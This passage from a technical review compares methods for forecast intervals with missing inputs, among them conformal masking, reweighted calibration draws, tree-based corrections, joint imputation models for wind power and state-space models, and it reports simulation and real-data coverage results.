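They prove that imputation preserves the overall guarantee if the procedure is symmetric, meaning that its result doesn't depend on the order of the cases. This holds whatever the reason for the gaps, because a case's missingness pattern is part of the case, and filling every case by the same rule leaves the cases as exchangeable as they were. Even filling every gap with zero gives 95% coverage overall, though the intervals are wider. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to imputation by random draws.

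Hourly solar or wind records don't meet these conditions exactly, because consecutive hours are not exchangeable and a fill that carries the previous row's value forward depends on row order.

Coverage can still miss its target for some patterns of missing inputs because every case gets the same correction. The same thing happened with the pooled errors in the earlier linear example, where coverage was close to 95% overall but only about 85% on incomplete rows. Starting from quantile regression should help because its intervals can vary in width, but in practice they vary too little. In the simulation from *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* that had 89.8% coverage overall, coverage was only 65.9% for cases missing the first two of the three inputs. Their intervals averaged 4.3 in length, while the formula for the ideal interval gives 6.1.

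### Calibration cases with the same gaps

Zaffran and colleagues fix this by deleting values from the calibration cases so that they have the same gaps as the new case. Suppose a solar plant's current 24-hour window lacks its last two output readings. *Exact masking* uses only the calibration windows that have no other gaps. It deletes those two readings from each window, fills them in and ranks the resulting errors.

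Exact masking, however, discards every calibration case that lacks an input the new case has. If each of ten inputs is missing 20% of the time, independently, only 11% of calibration cases are usable for a complete new case, and 33% for a new case that lacks five inputs. At a missing rate of 50%, these shares fall to 0.1% and 3%. A 95% interval needs at least 19 usable cases, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of errors and the interval is infinite.

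*Nested masking* keeps every calibration case. It deletes from each one any inputs the new case lacks, so some end up with more gaps than the new case. For each calibration case, it temporarily deletes those extra missing inputs from the new case, forecasts again and adjusts the ends of the resulting interval by that calibration case's error. The final interval comes from the distribution of all these ends. The extra deletions make it too wide, and the forecaster has to run the model repeatedly for every new case.

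Both guarantees assume that values are missing completely at random and that, given all the inputs, the outcome does not depend on which values are missing. Nested masking also assumes that losing further inputs never narrows the true range of outcomes, and its proof covers a slightly modified version of the procedure. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (2024), a follow-up, generalises the method to any chosen subset of calibration cases. According to Fan and colleagues, a 90% interval from this general version is guaranteed to have only at least 80% coverage.

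### Results with masking

Zaffran and colleagues simulated the ten-input linear design described earlier, deleting 20% of the values and aiming for 90% coverage. Coverage was lowest when only the strongest input remained. On that pattern, ordinary conformal intervals fell short of 90% even with large training sets. Exact masking gave 90% coverage both there and on complete cases, and its intervals approached the ideal length as the training set grew. Nested masking gave more than 90% coverage with longer intervals. When the researchers deleted 40% of the values, nested masking gave shorter and less variable intervals than exact masking, because exact masking had so few calibration cases left.

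The effect is clear when results are grouped by the number of missing inputs. The figures below come from *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data*, which repeats the comparison with eight inputs, 500 training cases, 250 calibration cases and 20% of values missing completely at random. Ordinary conformal intervals had 90.4% coverage overall, against a nominal level of 90%.

| Inputs missing | Ordinary: coverage | Ordinary: length | Exact masking: coverage | Exact masking: length |
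|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% | 6.1 | 91.1% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 6.1 | 90.1% | 5.5 |
| 3 | 84.6% | 6.1 | 90.5% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 75.0% | 6.1 | 89.9% | 8.9 |
| 7 | 59.1% | 6.1 | 91.0% | 12.6 |

When the chance of deletion depended on the deleted value itself, which violates the theorem's assumptions, intervals from exact masking still covered between 89.5% and 92.2% of outcomes in every group.

Zaffran and colleagues also deleted 20% of the numerical values from six public datasets. Ordinary conformal intervals reached 90% coverage overall on all six, but on three, including one on concrete strength, coverage was far below 90% for the worst pattern of missing values. Exact masking gave about 90% coverage for both the best and the worst pattern.

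Their trauma records, which have real gaps, cover 28,855 severely injured patients. The task is to predict a patient's platelet level on arrival at hospital from seven inputs, each missing between 0% and 24% of its values, 7% on average. The researchers compared only patterns of missing inputs with more than 200 patients. Every conformal method covered more than 90% overall, and masking brought the coverage for each pattern closer to 90% while shortening the intervals on average.

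For patients with complete records, the ordinary intervals had coverage below 90%, the reverse of the simulated results. Perhaps those patients' platelet levels vary more, for example because staff measured everything in the sickest cases. Values would then not be missing completely at random, so the improvement from masking on these records is encouraging but comes with no guarantee.

The simulated pattern also appears in a smaller set of Chinese provincial records with real missing values. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* uses these records to forecast the logarithm of foreign direct investment from three inputs at a nominal level of 90%. Of the usable records, 90 are complete, 59 lack the amount of foreign capital used and 221 lack court income. Ordinary conformal intervals of constant length covered 94.9% of the complete records but only 75.6% of those without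 the foreign-capital figure. The paper's own method, which masks calibration cases and gives more weight to those resembling the new case, covered 90.1% and 89.9% of the same groups. Its intervals were 3.0 long for complete records, 5.5 without foreign capital and 3.2 without court income, so they widened substantially only when the missing input mattered to the forecast.

Neither paper tested several imputed draws at forecast time. Zaffran and colleagues filled gaps with the best guess from a chain of regressions, and they mention that constant, mean and MICE imputation gave similar results. Their comparisons show that masking improves on single imputation with an ordinary correction, but don't include Rubin's rule.

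### Draws in the calibration set

Fan and colleagues remove the shortage of calibration cases by filling the gaps in the calibration set before masking. They draw a random value for each gap, using the outcome as well as the observed inputs, and then delete from every calibration case the inputs that the new case is missing. Every calibration case is then usable and has no gaps beyond those in the new case.

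The filled calibration cases may not resemble real ones, so the method reweights their errors. Suppose bright days make up 20% of real cases with the new case's pattern but only 10% of the filled calibration cases. Each bright-day error counts double in the ranking. The weights are estimated with a classifier trained to tell rows with only real values from rows that contain imputed ones.

With correct weights, the method has the nominal coverage for every pattern, even when values are missing not at random, because the weights involve only the observed inputs and the outcome, which the calibration set contains for cases with that pattern. For a rare pattern, the classifier has to extrapolate from other patterns, and errors in the weights can reduce coverage. The imputation model also has to be able to produce every value that occurs. The exact calculation is slow because the weights depend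 on the unknown outcome. A second version keeps each calibration case with probability proportional to its weight and then applies ordinary split conformal prediction, which cuts computing time by 90%.

In a simulation with ten inputs, half the values missing and only 100 calibration cases, both versions had about 90% coverage across all 1,023 patterns with at least one observed input. Their intervals were 30% shorter on average than those from nested masking. Exact masking gave no usable interval for some patterns. Ordinary conformal prediction after imputation had 90.6% coverage overall, but coverage was below 90% for more than 100 patterns and 61.8% for the worst. On the concrete data, with half the values deleted, both versions gave intervals 10% to 12% shorter than nested masking did.

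The reweighting contributed little in that simulation, where worst-pattern coverage was still about 89% without it. In a version with 100 inputs, the faster method covered about 91% in every group of patterns, but its intervals barely adapted. Their length rose only from 27.9 for the easiest tenth of patterns to 28.4 for the hardest, while the ideal length rose from about 19 to about 25. The forecasting model's own error was probably much larger than the differences between patterns.

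Although Fan and colleagues refer to multiple imputation, they draw only once for each gap in the calibration set and use a single best guess for the test input. Their study therefore doesn't compare conformal intervals with several draws at forecast time.

### Trees that accept missing values

Boosted trees can handle missing inputs without imputation. At each split, the program learns from the training rows which branch to use when that input is missing. A forecaster can train the trees to predict the ends of an interval directly, as in quantile regression. This requires no assumption about why values are missing, as long as future values go missing in the same way, and it takes little more computation than ordinary training.

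But the training set must contain enough rows for each pattern of missing inputs. Fan and colleagues tried quantile regression with such trees in the ten-input simulation, where 500 training rows had to cover about a thousand equally likely patterns. The intervals were 3.17 long on average. A correct 90% interval is 3.29 long even when every input is present, so these were overconfident overall. Coverage on the worst pattern was 71.2%.

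Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imputation*, replace the constant correction of ordinary conformal prediction with one that depends on which inputs are missing. They train boosted trees on incomplete rows and measure the errors on a calibration set. They then set the correction by using quantile regression to predict the size of each case's error from the output of every tree and indicators for its missing inputs.

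The indicators protect coverage. If more than 10% of the cases lacking input 3 had errors above their predicted correction, raising the coefficient of that input's indicator would reduce the training penalty, so the fitted regression can't leave such an imbalance. Including the new case in the fit extends this property to that case. For each input, this gives an exact guarantee of at least 90% coverage among cases that lack it. With one indicator for each pattern of missing inputs in the calibration set, the guarantee holds for each of those patterns. For other patterns, it is only approximate.

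The paper compares this with a baseline that replaces the tree outputs with MICE-imputed inputs and keeps the indicators. The table gives the baseline's results at a nominal level of 90%. The average shortfall is how many percentage points coverage falls below 90%, averaged over patterns, counting patterns above 90% as zero.

| Setting | Coverage | Average shortfall | Patterns below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
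| Simulated, missing completely at random | 86.1% | 3.9 points | 62 of 64 |
| Simulated, missing at random | 87.9% | 2.1 points | 8 of 8 |
| Simulated, inputs differ by pattern | 84.8% | 5.5 points | 51 of 64 |
| Intensive-care records | 89.0% | 4.9 points | 27 of 50 |

When the inputs' averages shifted with the pattern of missing values and their spread grew as more values went missing, the tree-based description gave 91.5% coverage, against 84.8% for the baseline. This is weak evidence against imputation in general, because both methods forecast with the same trees, trained on incomplete rows. The baseline uses the imputed values only in the regression that sets the correction, where they can have only a straight-line effect, while the tree outputs can represent curved relations. The baseline also doesn't combine the spread of several forecasts, so it doesn't test multiple imputation.

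The intensive-care task is to forecast length of stay from 300 summary measures in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The researchers trained on 3,000 stays, calibrated on 1,000 and tested on 2,331, with 50 patterns of real gaps. Nested masking didn't finish in a reasonable time, and exact masking gave extremely wide intervals. Of the remaining methods, the tree method gave the shortest intervals. Its average shortfall was below 0.5 points, slightly more than that of the two reweighting methods. Patterns with coverage below 85% occurred fewer than two times on average in the calibration set. With few inputs, the tree method is slower than several other methods.

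### Adding a conformal correction to Rubin's rule

A forecaster could combine conformal prediction with multiple imputation by dividing each calibration error by the standard deviation from Rubin's rule. The forecaster would then rank the scaled errors and use the value at the chosen rank in place of the multiplier 1.96. The guarantee on overall coverage still holds because the same rule generates the imputation draws for every case.

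In the linear example with 20% of rows incomplete, suppose a poor imputation model gives X₁ a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.6. With many draws, Rubin's rule alone covers 89.2% of outcomes on incomplete rows. Adding the conformal step raises the multiplier to about 2.06, which gives 95% coverage overall, 96.0% on complete rows and 90.8% on incomplete ones. Ordinary conformal prediction with a constant width would cover about 85% on incomplete rows. Combining Rubin's rule with the conformal step would partly correct for the imputation model's error, but none of the conformal studies above tested this combination.

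### Modelling inputs and output together

The wind studies come closest to comparing several draws at forecast time with other methods. Wen and colleagues (2022) fit a random forest for each input and for the future output, predicting each from all the others. To fill a gap, the program finds the training rows whose predicted values are closest to the prediction for the gap and copies the actual value from one of them at random. It cycles through all the missing values several times so that each filled-in value takes account of the others. It also treats the future output as a gap, so the forecast distribution already includes V.

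The data are simulated output for three wind farms in South Carolina, so the original record has no gaps. The forecasts use the previous six hours of output. The table gives the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better, with 20% of readings deleted at scattered times.

| Method | 1 hour ahead | 6 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of all past output, ignoring recent readings | 18.6 | 18.6 |
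| Mean fill, then a normal distribution | 9.2 | 15.9 |
| Random forest fill, then a normal distribution | 7.5 | 15.5 |
| Random forest fill, then quantile regression | 7.8 | 15.4 |
| Recurrent neural network that fills its own gaps | 7.8 | 16.5 |
| Joint model with a fixed form of distribution | 11.5 | 22.4 |
| Joint model with random forests | 6.9 | 14.7 |
| Quantile regression on complete data | 6.9 | 15.1 |

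The joint model with a fixed form of distribution scored worse than every method that filled gaps first, so drawing inputs and output together is not enough by itself. At six hours it scored worse than ignoring recent readings. Wen and colleagues attribute its poor scores to a distribution that didn't fit the data.

For point forecasts one hour ahead, the random forest version reduced the typical error only from 16.1% to 15.9% of capacity compared with a random forest fill. The probabilistic score improved by 8%, from 7.5 to 6.9. This is expected from the variance argument, since using several draws mainly improves the spread. But the two comparisons used different forecasting models, which may explain part of the larger gain in the probabilistic score.

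The random forest version is slow to train and has to cycle through the missing values again for every forecast. Wen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that generates whole rows of data from a few hidden variables. At forecast time it generates many candidate rows, weights each by how well it matches the observed readings, and resamples them according to those weights. Training took 7 minutes instead of 41. With data from all three farms, the random forest version would have needed more than two hours, while the autoencoder took only slightly longer than 7 minutes.

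The faster model's scores were 7.3, 9.7 and 11.5 for one, two and three hours ahead with 20% of readings missing. These were better than filling gaps first but worse than the random forest version at every lead time. Its one-hour score rose gradually from 6.9 with 5% missing to 7.5 with 25% missing. Adding complete data from the two neighbouring farms lowered the one-hour score at 20% missing from 7.3 to 6.9, or to 7.1 when the neighbours were also missing 20% of their readings. Data from neighbouring farms are partly redundant inputs, which reduce V.

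Both joint models assume that values are missing at random and that the relation between past and future output stays stable. Wen and colleagues consider the first assumption reasonable for sensor and communication failures, but not for a sensor that fails whenever output drops below a threshold.

### Retraining without the missing inputs

A forecaster can also train a new model on the inputs that are still available. In the linear example, a regression of the outcome on X₂ alone has an error variance of σ² + V, so its ordinary interval has the correct width without imputation or any estimate of V.

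Wen and colleagues (2022) report that Tawn, Browell and Dinwoodie (2020), who studied wind farms, found that good imputation helped when the training data had gaps, but that retraining without the missing inputs gave better forecasts when the test input had gaps. Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison for one pattern, in which the latest reading is missing. The typical error one hour ahead was 15.3% of capacity with retraining, 15.1% with a random forest fill, 15.0% with their joint model and 16.2% with mean filling. Retraining did no better than good imputation, but the differences are small, and the comparison covers only point forecasts, not the width or coverage of a retrained model's intervals.

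Retraining on every past row that has the remaining inputs assumes that the fact that an input is missing carries no information about the outcome. Retraining only on rows with the same inputs missing avoids that assumption but leaves few rows, as with the pattern submodels for patient records.

The main drawback is that each pattern of missing inputs requires a separate model. If a model trains in seconds, the forecaster can wait until a pattern occurs before training one for it, but this is harder with a large neural network.

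### One model for every pattern

Wen (2023), in *Probabilistic wind power forecasting resilient to missing values*, uses a quantile regression network that needs neither imputation nor retraining. The network multiplies some of its parameters by the missingness indicators, so they change with the missingness pattern. It then produces the lowest quantile and adds a non-negative amount for each higher one, which prevents the lower end of an interval from crossing the upper end.

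The approach assumes nothing about why values are missing. Wen tested it with values missing completely at random and with values missing not at random, and reports that it scores better than the 2022 joint model and needs an acceptable amount of computation. It is therefore one of the few methods that have been compared with several draws of the test inputs. Its advantage should be largest when gaps are informative, because the joint model's draws assume they are not. Like any model that learns from the pattern of missing values, it depends on future gaps having the same causes as past ones.

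### Models that skip missing readings

A *state-space model* can skip a missing reading. It keeps a running estimate of the plant's condition and of the variance of that estimate. Each hour it projects the estimate forward, which increases the variance, then corrects it with the new reading, which reduces the variance. If the reading is missing, the model omits the correction. Jones described this method for one family of linear models in 1980, and Kohn and Ansley extended it to a wider family in 1986.

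Suppose output is measured from its average, and next hour's output is 0.9 times this hour's plus noise with variance 1. With the latest reading present, the forecast variance is 1 and the 95% interval extends 1.96 on either side of the forecast. If the latest reading is missing, the variance is 1 + 0.9² = 1.81 and the interval extends 2.64. If the last two are missing, it extends 3.08, and after a very long outage it levels off at 4.50. The added variance, V, can be calculated exactly from the model with almost no computation. Multiple imputation with the same model and many draws would give the same intervals.

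This works for linear models with normal errors and values missing at random. Wen and colleagues write that these models suit only point forecasts, but the variance calculation also gives an interval. The main obstacle is nonlinear relations, such as the one between wind speed and power. Neither of their wind studies tests a state-space model.
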